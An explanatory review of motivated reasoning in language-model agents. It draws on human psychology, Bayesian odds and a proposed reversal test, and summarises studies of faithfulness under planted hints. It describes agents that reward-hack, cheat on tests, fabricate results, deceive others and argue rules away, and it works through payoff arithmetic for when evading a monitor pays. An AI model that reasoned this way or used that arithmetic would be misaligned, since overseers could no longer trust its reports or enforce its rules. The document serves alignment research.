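# Motivated Reasoning in Language Models: Do Reasoning Traces Bend Toward Finishing the Task?

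## What motivated reasoning is, in people and in language models

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by how useful a conclusion would be, not only by the evidence for it. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. AI researchers now use the term for a pattern in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They find it mostly in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results.

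Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to write a function that sorts a list, and forbids it to use the programming language's built-in sorting routine. After its own attempts keep failing, the agent writes in its working notes that the automatic tests check only the function's output, so calling the built-in routine is acceptable. The agent may well be right about the tests, but the rule applies whether or not anyone would notice a violation, so the argument is useful only for letting the agent finish the task.

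A task-completing conclusion is a belief that, if true, would permit a model to finish its assigned goal. Examples include "the tests will not check", "this live system is only a simulation" and "that rule does not cover this case". Models do reach such conclusions, but it is hard to tell why. The evidence may have supported the conclusion, the model may have made a mistake, it may have started from a sensible expectation, or it may have favored the conclusion because it was useful.

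The working notes in the example are a reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before or between its answers and actions. Developers shape the behaviour of such models partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted toward the behaviour that earned reward. For a coding task, the reward may depend only on whether the tests pass. That leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a model in one of the company's own training runs that kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Reward hacking concerns what a model does, whereas motivated reasoning concerns how it reaches a conclusion. Either can occur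 without the other, since a model can hack a reward without writing any justification, or argue its way to a convenient belief when no reward is at stake.

### Goals that steer reasoning in people

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) sorted a large body of experiments by the goal of people's reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda argues that both goals influence reasoning by affecting which memories, rules and strategies people use. Accuracy goals favour the strategies people consider most appropriate, and directional goals favour those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

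The evidence that accuracy goals affect reasoning is fairly strong. In several experiments, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions than people who did not. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this expectation reduced bias if people formed it before they saw the information, but made no difference if they formed it afterwards, just before answering. So the goal seems to have affected how people took in the evidence, and not merely how they presented their answers.

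People with directional goals cannot simply believe what they like. They try to build a case that would persuade an impartial observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. A student who wants to believe in a successful academic future may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why certain personality traits suit a scholar. The student does not notice that other memories would support the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this. Several paragraphs of sober argument in a model's reasoning trace are therefore no sign that the reasoning was impartial, because on Kunda's account a motivated reasoner would produce them too.

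In 1991, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the resulting double standard as a difference between two questions, which Dawson, Gilovich and Regan restate in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. All but the most outlandish claims have some support, and almost any evidence can be criticized, so people tend to reach the answer they hoped for in both cases.

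Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) observed this uneven scrutiny in *Motivated Skepticism*. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes two of their experiments. In one, people put a drop of saliva on a strip that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The experimenters had told some people that a colour change meant health and others that it meant illness, so the same result was bad news for the first group and good news for the second. Those who got the bad news waited longer before they accepted it. In the other experiment, people judged a student by turning over cards of information, most of it unflattering. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept looking for something favourable.

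Uneven scrutiny can improve reasoning. Dawson and colleagues showed this with a logic puzzle that most people fail. They gave 44 undergraduates a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and told each student whether he or she had scored high or low. The students then had to test the rule that everyone of one emotional type had died early. Each of four cards stood for a person and showed either the person's type or whether the person died early or late. Students had to pick the two cards that could reveal an exception when turned over, which were the card showing the type named in the rule and the card showing a late death. People usually overlook the late death. When the rule implied an early death for their own type, 46% of students solved the puzzle, compared with 10% when it concerned the other type.

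Students who wanted to reject the rule looked for an exception, which is what the puzzle requires. A motivated reasoner can therefore be right, and a right answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. The reasoning was at fault because the two groups searched the same puzzle with different care, depending on whom the answer threatened.

### When a strong expectation looks like bias

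Critics in the 1970s objected that every experiment offered as evidence of motivated reasoning could also be explained without a motive. People might draw self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. Kunda calls this the most damaging objection the field had faced.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise a modern version of the objection to two standard designs. In one, researchers describe the same scientific methods to everyone but vary whether the result suits the reader's politics. In the other, they present the same information as coming from a friendly or a hostile party. Both designs change other things along with the motive, so a difference in responses does not show that the motive caused it. Prior belief is an obvious alternative cause.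 A reader who learns that a study contradicts everything else she has read on a subject has some reason to doubt the study, whatever she would like to be true. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument in 2019. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, draw on both and refer to the "observational equivalence" of the two explanations, meaning that a rational learner and a motivated one can behave alike.

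Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change belief, makes the difficulty exact. In terms of odds it takes one line:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, that the computer system it is using is simulated. It then finds three independent clues, each five times more likely if the system is real. A sound reasoner would divide the odds by five for each clue, which gives 19/125, or 0.152 to 1, and a probability of about 13% that the system is simulated. A reasoner with the same starting odds that treats each clue as only 1.5 times more likely if the system is real would end with odds of 5.6 to 1, or about 85%.

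Another agent might have good grounds for a stronger expectation, perhaps because nearly every system it has worked on was a practice copy. It would start at odds of 999 to 1 and give each clue its full weight.

| Reasoner | Starting odds for "simulated" | Weight given to each clue | "Simulated" after three clues | After five such clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, moderate expectation | 19 to 1 | 5 | 13% | 0.6% |
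| Sound, strong expectation | 999 to 1 | 5 | 89% | 24% |
| Underweights the clues | 19 to 1 | 1.5 | 85% | 71% |

After three clues, the agent with the strong expectation is the most confident that the system is simulated, yet it has reasoned correctly. Its starting odds may be wrong, but they reflect what it had reason to expect before it saw the clues, and it revises them at the proper rate, as the last column shows. Anyone who judged these reasoners only by their belief after three clues would group the second with the third, although they differ in how much weight they give each clue.

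Even a wrong weight is not yet a motive. People in experiments often give all evidence too little weight, welcome or not, which psychologists call conservatism. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, offers a formula that keeps the two apart. Take logarithms, so that Bayes' rule becomes a sum, and add one more term:

log new odds = log old odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (pull of the motive)

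The number φ is the reasoner's susceptibility. When φ is zero, the formula is Bayes' rule. When it is above zero, the reasoner acts as if it had received an extra signal favouring the more attractive conclusion. In the example, each clue that the system is real should count for a factor of 5 but counts for only 1.5, as if it came with an imaginary clue, worth a factor of 3.3, that the system is simulated. The bias is that the weights depend on the wanted conclusion, so the extra signal favours the other answer when that answer becomes the convenient one. A conservative reasoner would also underweight the clues, but by the same amount whichever answer was convenient.

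### How psychologists have answered the objection

Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replies that the objection conflates two steps. Bayes' rule allows a prior belief to shape the final belief, but it does not specify how a reasoner should set the likelihood ratio. Someone who discounted evidence merely for disagreeing with the prior would never learn anything unwelcome. Ditto's review of 51 political studies therefore included only experiments in which people rated the quality of the information itself, not those that measured only general attitudes afterwards. Both liberals and conservatives rated virtually identical information as better when it favored their side. Ditto adds that some experiments, including the 1992 study with Lopez, had equated people's prior beliefs across conditions and still found the effect.

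This answers much of the objection but probably not all of it. When nobody knows how reliable a source is, its message can be fair evidence about the source. An adult who steps on a bathroom scale and sees a reading of 20 kilograms rightly concludes that the scale is broken. Similarly, a reader who thinks less of a study because its result is startling may be reasoning well.

Thaler's experiment was designed to make bias hard to explain by prior belief. Participants first answered questions such as how immigration or gun laws had affected violence, giving estimates they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their estimate, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because they considered both directions equally likely, the message carried no information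 about its source. Participants nonetheless rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that went against it, which is a moderate bias. Messages on neutral topics scored in between. The sample was about 1,000 Americans, and the effect appeared separately on eight of nine political topics and held up a year later in a new sample.

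Another remedy is to collect judgments from people who do not yet know which conclusion the evidence supports. *Of preferences and priors* used ratings that participants made before seeing a study's result as a benchmark for the ratings of people who had seen it. Preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased the ratings of those who had seen the result, so the objection was only partly right about partisans.

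Little and Nunnari reached a narrower result by varying the order in which people received information. A rational learner should end up with the same belief regardless of the order. In their first study, people read arguments about real American ballot propositions and learned, either before or after the arguments, which party's supporters backed the measure. The order made no difference, which counts against the idea that party loyalty biased their reading. In a follow-up study, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. People assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure than those assigned to argue against when they learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely when they knew it from the start.

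The dispute is unresolved. Williams (2025), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, argues that the common responses to such critics fail, and that progress needs a better theory of how attachment to a group leads to motivated reasoning. For language models, the finding on assigned sides may be the most suggestive. Those participants had no party line to defend, only a side assigned a few minutes earlier, and learning their side first changed how they interpreted the facts. An agent also usually gets its task before its evidence. This is only an analogy, since a person and a model may not respond to an assignment in the same way.

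### A definition for models, and a test

We can call the sorting agent's reasoning motivated without assuming that it wanted to finish. Kunda declined to take up the "thorny issue" of how motives are represented in the mind, and the extra term in Thaler's formula is only a number that shifts the odds. Similarly, a model's reasoning is motivated when its interpretation of the evidence depends on which conclusion would let it finish its task. "Interpretation" here means what the model writes and what it goes on to do, which leaves open whether models hold beliefs in any fuller sense. Anthropic applied the term "motivated reasoning" to incidents in 2026 in which models mistook the real internet for a simulation, though it wrote only that the models "may have" interpreted the evidence so as to keep that belief.

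The definition leads to an experiment called the reversal test. The experimenter keeps the evidence the same, changes which conclusion allows the task to be finished, and checks whether the interpretation of the evidence changes too.

With the simulated system, the experimenter would write two versions of the task. In one, the agent has to extract a file from a computer and may go ahead only if the computer is a practice copy. In the other, it has to repair a fault and must stop if the computer is a practice copy. Both versions give the same three clues, word for word. The experimenter runs each version many times, because a model's output varies from run to run, and compares how often the model concludes that the computer is a practice copy.

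If the answer is about 85% in both versions, the agent has a strong expectation or gives all evidence too little weight, and there is no sign of a motive. If it is about 13% in both, the agent is reasoning soundly. A motive would make the answers differ between the two versions. If the motive is equally strong in both directions, then when "simulated" is the useful answer, each clue counts for 1.5 and the agent ends at 85%. When "real" is the useful answer, the imaginary extra signal adds to each clue instead of offsetting it, so each clue counts for almost 17 and "simulated" drops below 1%.

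The test's main advantage is that it compares two versions of the same situation, so the experimenter does not have to know that the correct weight was 5. Outside a textbook, nobody knows the correct weight. As Little and Nunnari point out, one cannot grade a change of belief against Bayes' rule without the true likelihoods, and these are unknown for a clue such as an unexpectedly detailed company website.

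However, the test shares a weakness that Tappin and colleagues identified in psychology research. Changing which conclusion is useful means changing the instructions, and the instructions are evidence about the setting. A request to repair a fault is a slight sign that the computer is real, because people seldom ask for repairs to a practice copy. Some of the gap could therefore come from reasonable inference from that evidence. The best protection is to write two versions that imply the same thing about the setting and differ only in what the agent may do next, though such versions are hard to write.

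Experimenters can also run checks on models that would be difficult or impossible with people. They can show a fresh copy of the model a single clue, with no task attached, and compare its interpretation with the one the model made while working. This out-of-context judgement serves the same purpose as the blinded ratings in *Of preferences and priors*. In resampling, the experimenter restarts the model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the earlier text, to see how its behaviour changes. The restarted model carries over only the text the experimenter leaves in place, whereas a person would remember the earlier version of the experiment. Experimenters can also vary whether the task is stated before or after the clues, but order alone can affect people's memory for reasons unrelated to motive and may well affect models similarly.

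### Neighbouring faults

An honest error does not depend on what would be convenient. An agent might see the word "staging" in a web address and conclude that the site is a test copy, when the company uses that word for a live service. If the agent draws the same conclusion even when doing so means giving up on the task, the error is honest and the remedy is better information. A single trace seldom shows whether a convenient mistake was honest or motivated, because both look the same in writing.

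Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model might confirm a user's claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The user's opinion causes this bias, which can occur even when there is no task to finish. Researchers can detect it by changing only the stated opinion and seeing whether the answer changes. Sycophancy can overlap with motivated reasoning toward finishing a task, because a user who sets a task normally wants it done. An agent that decides a rule does not apply may be biased toward finishing the task, pleasing the user, or both.

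Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reports what determined the model's answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question contains a stray note suggesting that the answer is C, and the model picks C and writes a derivation that never mentions the note. If the note determined the answer, the trace is unfaithful. The derivation is then conclusion-first reasoning, also called rationalization, which is reasoning written to support an answer already settled on. Motivated reasoning often takes that form, but it can also be faithful. For example, the sorting agent's trace may accurately record the bad argument that led the agent to break the rule.

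In deliberate deception, the model reads the evidence correctly but reports it falsely. For example, the agent writes in its trace that the rule forbids the built-in routine, uses the routine anyway, and tells the programmer that it wrote the sorting code by hand. A motivated reasoner misreads the rule instead, so it might openly tell the programmer that it used the routine and explain why it thought the rule allowed it.

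Anthropic also lists recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, as a separate failure. An agent that correctly concludes that a system is real and continues anyway has not distorted the evidence. In practice, recklessness and motivated reasoning can be difficult to tell apart. A model that writes "this is probably a simulation" just before a damaging step may have given too little weight to clues that the system was real, or the belief may not have affected what it did next. One way to find out is to delete the sentence, restart the model from that point, and see whether it still takes the step.

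## Theories of why rewarding finished tasks could bend reasoning

Some theories hold that rewarding an agent for finishing tasks favours motivated reasoning, even though developers do not ask for convenient conclusions and, in the simplest case, do not grade the reasoning at all. Other theories hold that motivated reasoning could arise without any reward, either from the human text that models learn from or from the way a model continues its own earlier writing.

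### When breaking a rule pays

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models capable of such an attack seem able to understand the safety instructions against it. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that models violate those instructions because their training focuses on reward.

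Baum analyses an agent that receives a positive reward for accomplishing its mission and a negative one when a monitor, a second model or classifier that reads its reasoning or actions and flags bad behaviour, detects a safety violation. The monitor misses some violations, so they go unpunished. If breaking the safety rules yields more expected reward than keeping them, even after penalties, training can favour what Baum calls an instrumental interpretation of the rules. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from touching outside systems. A cooperative agent would treat the rule as evidence of what the developer wants, and infer that the developer also objects to tricking a colleague into touching them. An agent with an instrumental interpretation treats the rule as an obstacle and looks for a way around it.

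Some made-up numbers illustrate the condition. Suppose that finishing the task earns 10 points and a detected violation costs 20. An agent that keeps the rule finishes 10% of the time, and an agent that breaks it finishes 90% of the time. If the monitor detects a violation with probability p, the expected payoffs are:

keeping the rule: 0.1 × 10 = 1

breaking the rule: 0.9 × 10 − 20 × p = 9 − 20p

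Breaking the rule yields a higher expected reward than keeping it whenever the chance of detection, p, is below 40%. This threshold is the improvement in the chance of finishing (0.8) times the reward (10), divided by the penalty (20). It therefore depends heavily on how hard the task is for an agent that obeys the rule. If obeying succeeded 85% of the time, breaking the rule would yield more only when p was below 2.5%. The incentive to break the rule is therefore greatest on tasks with no good legitimate route.

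Economists have reasoned about crime in this way since Gary Becker's work in 1968. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and considers a task with no legitimate solution. If stopping earns nothing, a detected violation loses only the reward for the task, and the attempt itself carries no penalty, then attempting a violation is never worse for the agent than stopping.

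A better monitor or a larger penalty would lower the temptation. Baum accepts that better monitoring can help but expects a "cat-and-mouse game", because further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. In Gans and Holden's model, even rare random audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot know in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the reward. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit frequency will deter every type.

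Developers also train models directly to follow rules. Baum doubts that this is enough, because an agent that can tell this training apart from ordinary task training may learn to follow the rules only during the rule training. It could then explain a safety rule well when asked but still fail to apply it during an attack.

These theories describe what training can favour, but reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. If a model never attempts a violation during training, training can't reinforce it, however much reward it would have earned.

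### How reward reaches reasoning that nobody grades

Baum argues that a similar analysis explains why training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward does not directly evaluate the reasoning. The usual mechanics of reinforcement learning show how this could happen. A model produces its reasoning trace and its action as one continuous text, and the probability of the whole text is a product of two parts. In logarithms:

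log P(trace and action) = log P(trace) + log P(action, given the trace)

Common training methods raise this sum after a well-rewarded run and lower it after a poorly rewarded one. They adjust both terms, so rewarding the action also makes the trace that preceded it more likely, even if the grader never reads the trace.

Suppose the model in the example writes one of two sentences before it acts. After "the rule covers this case", it breaks the rule in 5% of runs. After "the rule does not cover this case", it breaks the rule in 95%. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, breaking the rule is worth 5 points on average and keeping it is worth 1. Runs with the first sentence then average 1.2 points and runs with the second average 4.8, so training makes the second sentence more common. If the monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rule is worth −1 on average. The averages are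 then 0.9 and −0.9, so training makes the first sentence more common. Whether the rule actually covers the case does not affect either result.

Rewarding finished tasks may lead the model to argue that a rule does not apply, rather than admit that it does and break it anyway. One reason is that earlier training has usually taught the model to obey the rules it recognizes. It would then rarely break a rule after admitting that it applies, so reward would have few such runs to reinforce. Arguing that the rule does not apply lets the model proceed without overcoming that training.

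The other reason is that the monitor may read the trace. Suppose a persuasive justification cuts the chance of detection from 50% to 20%. This raises the expected reward for breaking the rule from −1 to 5, while following the rule still earns 1.

A well-known theory of human self-deception has the same structure. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar has to suppress the truth while telling a different story, and the strain can show. Someone who believes the story avoids that strain, and other people may be more forgiving if it turns out to be false. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in the same year that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument. They argued that people look for reasons that will persuade others, which makes them one-sided when they build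 their own case but fairly good at judging someone else's.

Evolution and reinforcement learning both select on results, and a monitor that reads traces is an audience to persuade. The comparison with von Hippel and Trivers is weaker in one respect, because their theory depends on outward signs of lying, such as nervousness, which a model does not have. An admission in the trace would reveal the deception, but a model could avoid making one by believing a false argument or simply by not writing the truth down.

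We cannot tell from payoffs which of these a model will learn. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same, in training, as a penalty for getting caught, and predicts that the AI will end up motivated to avoid getting caught. That motivation would lead to deliberate deception, but a model that sincerely misreads the rule could earn the same reward.

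### Selection of habits

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models in terms closer to what training does to them. Betley borrows the definition of a cognitive pattern from an earlier essay: "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". One example is a cleaning robot's tendency to grab whatever it recognizes as trash in the middle of its view. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it, and training can increase or decrease that influence.

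Motivated reasoning could be such a pattern. In some training runs, a model blocked by a rule might look for an interpretation under which the rule does not apply, find one, and finish the task. If those runs earned more reward, training would strengthen the tendency to look for such interpretations. This tendency would not have to involve estimating the reward or the chance of detection, so it could continue after training, when there is no reward to earn, and even where it does harm.

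This account is compatible with Baum's. The incentive analysis identifies which behaviour earns reward, and selection explains how a model could acquire that behaviour without aiming at reward. Evidence that models do not seek reward would therefore not refute the selection account. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking. Researchers take versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and train them on synthetic documents about what the model's grader favours and what another authority, such as the user or the law, favours. They then check whether later versions follow the grader's preferences more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This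 is a single replication on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model more reward-seeking. Olmo may still have acquired habits that happened to earn reward.

### Imitation of human excuses

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text written mostly by people, including their rationalizations. A model that predicts such text well should be able to produce excuses, and even without any reward for doing so, it may produce them whenever the situation resembles one in which a person would.

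Imitation is one possible cause. koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, found that three models became motivated reasoners after training on the written outputs of a model that already was one. But their training data came from a single motivated reasoner, whereas ordinary text mixes excuses with careful argument and criticism of other people's excuses.

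If models simply copied human faults, they should also show the standard human biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this with 30 items and scored each answer by whether it leaned toward or against the human bias. Every model leaned against it on average, at every length of reasoning allowed, with mean scores between −0.23 and −0.10. The exception was anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates toward it. Reasoning models were also no less biased than similar models that did not reason first. These results count against wholesale imitation, though not decisively. Textbooks and articles describe the famous biases along with the correct answers, so a model may have learned to avoid them, or even to overcorrect. There is much less text warning a coding agent against finding reasons to get around an instruction.

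Imitation also complicates the argument from incentives. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that pattern completion without a reward signal can explain human behaviour at least as well as reward-based theories can. It offers a general construction by which a pattern-completing system can simulate a reward-based one. If that is right, behaviour that looks finely tuned to a reward is not proof that the reward shaped it. With models, at least, researchers can change the training and see whether the behaviour changes.

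### The pull of a model's own earlier text

A language model generates each word based on all the text before it. Suppose an agent writes early on that it is working in a practice environment, then acts accordingly for forty steps. The text so far is a record of work in a practice environment, so the most likely continuation also treats the environment as practice, even if the forty-first step turns up a clue that it is real.

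This pull toward consistency applies whether or not a conclusion is convenient. If the agent had begun by writing that the system was real, the pull would have helped preserve that belief, and the agent might have stopped too readily. Consistency alone is therefore not motivated reasoning, but it can amplify a motive. A slight initial preference for "simulated" could lead the agent to open with that claim, and the pull toward consistency could then keep the agent from dropping it, even in the face of evidence that would have overcome the preference alone.

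People have an additional reason to stay consistent, which is that they often have to defend what they have done. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) models an employee whose employer evaluates past decisions, but who has some say over the standard of evaluation:

standard applied = (1 − γ) × employer's default standard + γ × employee's preferred standard

The employee can propose any standard the employer would find acceptable, and γ measures how much influence the proposal has. The employer then compares what the employee did with the best anyone could have done under the resulting standard.

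Suppose a manager has bought a machine that turned out to be a mistake. By the default standard, never buying it would have scored 0, buying and then scrapping it scores −1, and continuing to use it scores −2. The manager could propose judging by production capacity instead, which gives continuing a score of 4 and the other two courses 0. With γ at one half, the blended scores are 1 for continuing, −0.5 for scrapping and 0 for never buying. Continuing now looks like the best of the three, so the manager does best to argue for capacity and keep the machine. A manager who accepted the default standard and scrapped the machine would fall one point short of the best score. The need to defend the purchase has produced a sunk-cost effect, in which a past mistake leads to further losses.

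An agent could face a similar incentive if its grader reads a final report. After probing several forbidden systems, the agent would look better if judged by the standard "the exercise allowed this" than by the one it was given, and stopping halfway would undermine that defence. This incentive disappears if the grader checks only whether the task is finished, but the earlier text still influences the agent's reasoning.

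### Why permission may be the weak point

Training also rewards accurate beliefs when success depends on them. A coding agent that is wrong about which file contains a fault will not repair it. Pressure toward bias should therefore be strongest where a false belief does not reduce the agent's chance of success. Beliefs about permission fit that description, because the built-in sorting routine works equally well whether or not the rule forbids it.

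If this is right, an agent's beliefs about whether it will be caught should be fairly accurate. An agent that wrongly concludes "the tests will not check" is penalized, so training should correct that mistake, at least for the kinds of checks the agent encounters in training. Agents should therefore wrongly conclude that "the rule does not apply" more often than that "nobody will notice".

Training may distort some factual beliefs as easily as beliefs about permission. If developers train an agent only on practice systems, it never loses reward for believing that a system is simulated. It has no chance to learn how real systems differ, and may assume that they are simulated too. In the incidents Anthropic assessed, models mistook the real internet for a simulation, which could have come from this assumption as well as from a motive. Overconfidence about difficult tasks could also survive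 training, since an agent that overrates its chances will keep trying and will sometimes succeed where a realistic agent would have given up.

A system trained only to predict accurately would get no reward for finishing tasks. LawZero, a non-profit, is developing such a system, called Scientist AI, and claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in it. Because it is trained only to predict, however, it is not a direct substitute for an agent that has tasks to finish.

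Several experiments fit the prediction about permission. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In one run, two people had each privately refused to work with a third. The agent correctly recognized that a statement was false and changed only the moral label, concluding "it's not a lie". Of the runs in which an agent acknowledged the problem in its trace and then misdirected others, about half ended in motivated reasoning of some kind.

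In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of runs overall. In their traces, these models called the tests "the source of truth" or treated the prohibition as a rule for "the normal case". The study compares this reasoning to that of human offenders who accept a norm in general but suspend it in a particular situation. When the researchers added one sentence stating which instruction took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

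A model that considered only its chance of passing the test would have had the same reason to cheat after that sentence as before. The result fits better with a habit of exploiting unclear rules, but it also fits honest uncertainty about which instruction mattered. Those five models resolved the conflict in the way that let them pass, which supports the first explanation, though they may have treated tests as authoritative for ordinary reasons. An experiment in which following the specification was the easier way to finish would help distinguish the two explanations.

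Sometimes a model's reasoning never addresses whether an action is allowed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that treated safety constraints or missing data as "defects" blocking a performance target, which closely resembles Baum's instrumental interpretation. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, honestly reported below-target patient satisfaction when its instructions demanded the result outright, but invented higher scores when they offered an incentive instead. In the second case, its reasoning never mentioned a rule against fabrication. The paper suggests that an outright demand is easier to refuse because it makes the conflict with the rules obvious. A search for twisted justifications would have missed the fabrication, because the trace contained an omission rather than a bad argument.

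### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about when the bias should appear.

| Account | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Models trained with detection below the break-even point become more biased than otherwise identical models trained with detection above it |
| Selection of habits | The bias follows what earned reward in training, and persists for a while in settings where it no longer pays |
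| Imitation | The bias is present before any reinforcement learning, and is strongest in situations where people commonly make excuses |
| Pull of earlier text | The model defends whatever it wrote first, convenient or not, and stops when the experimenter deletes that text |

Imitation alone does not easily explain why motivated reasoning would grow during reinforcement learning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports such growth in models whose behaviour was moving away from their written principles. Imitation could still produce the first examples, which reward then strengthens.

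An out-of-context judgement alone cannot separate the pull of earlier text from the effects of training, because it removes both the earlier text and the task. If a fresh copy of the model then reads the clue correctly, either change could be the reason. A better test would give another fresh copy the same clue and the task, but none of the earlier work. If that copy also misreads the clue, the earlier text cannot be responsible.

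Experimenters can also vary how useful an action is without changing whether the rules allow it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares a setting where a permitted shortcut is useful with one where it is useless. If a model takes the shortcut equally often in both, the shortcut's usefulness does not drive the choice. The comparison measures actions, so a study of reasoning would also have to record how the model interprets the rules in each setting.

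Incident records are much less suited to this work, because many possible causes were present at once. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compared criminological explanations of the 2026 incidents with technical ones, including reward hacking and unclear authorization. The record was consistent with both explanations in every pairing.

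## Prompt experiments on answers fixed before the reasons are written

Since 2023, researchers have used quizzes to look for conclusion-first reasoning. An incident has many possible causes, but in a quiz an experimenter can change one line of the prompt and see the effect on the answer and the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

In the most common experiment, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The researcher then asks the same question with a cue that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the case counts as influenced, and the researcher sets aside all other cases. For each influenced case, the researcher checks whether the reasoning trace mentions the cue, usually by having another model read it. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the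 trace mentions the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), some of their cues were answers attributed to an authority, and others were patterns in where the correct answers appeared in worked examples. Both kinds shifted the models' answers, and the traces never mentioned the cues.

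The rate at which traces mention the hint needs a correction for chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose 100 answers move to the hinted option, but 20 of them would have moved there without any hint. The hint did not influence those 20, so the corrected rate leaves them out. If 40 traces mention the hint, the raw rate is 40%, but the corrected rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

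### How often models admit using the hint

In April 2025, Anthropic applied the design to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata that contained the answer. Others suggested wrongdoing, such as a message that the model had "gained unauthorized access to the system" and could decide whether to use the answer it had found there.

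On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also report more of it. Reporting rates rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, often writing a false argument for the rewarded answer instead. This experiment comes closest to motivated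 reasoning, because the reward favoured one conclusion over the others. But the models had learned which quiz answers were rewarded, which is different from misjudging whether a rule or a fact allowed them to continue a task.

Later results vary widely. Young tested 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 answers influenced by hints. Faithfulness rates averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that R1 scored higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge counted more kinds of statements as admissions, and the provider may have updated the model.

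The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young scored the same answers in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and counted any match as an admission. It sent only the traces without a match to a panel of models.

| Hint | Admission rate, Claude judge | Admission rate, phrase search first |
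|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

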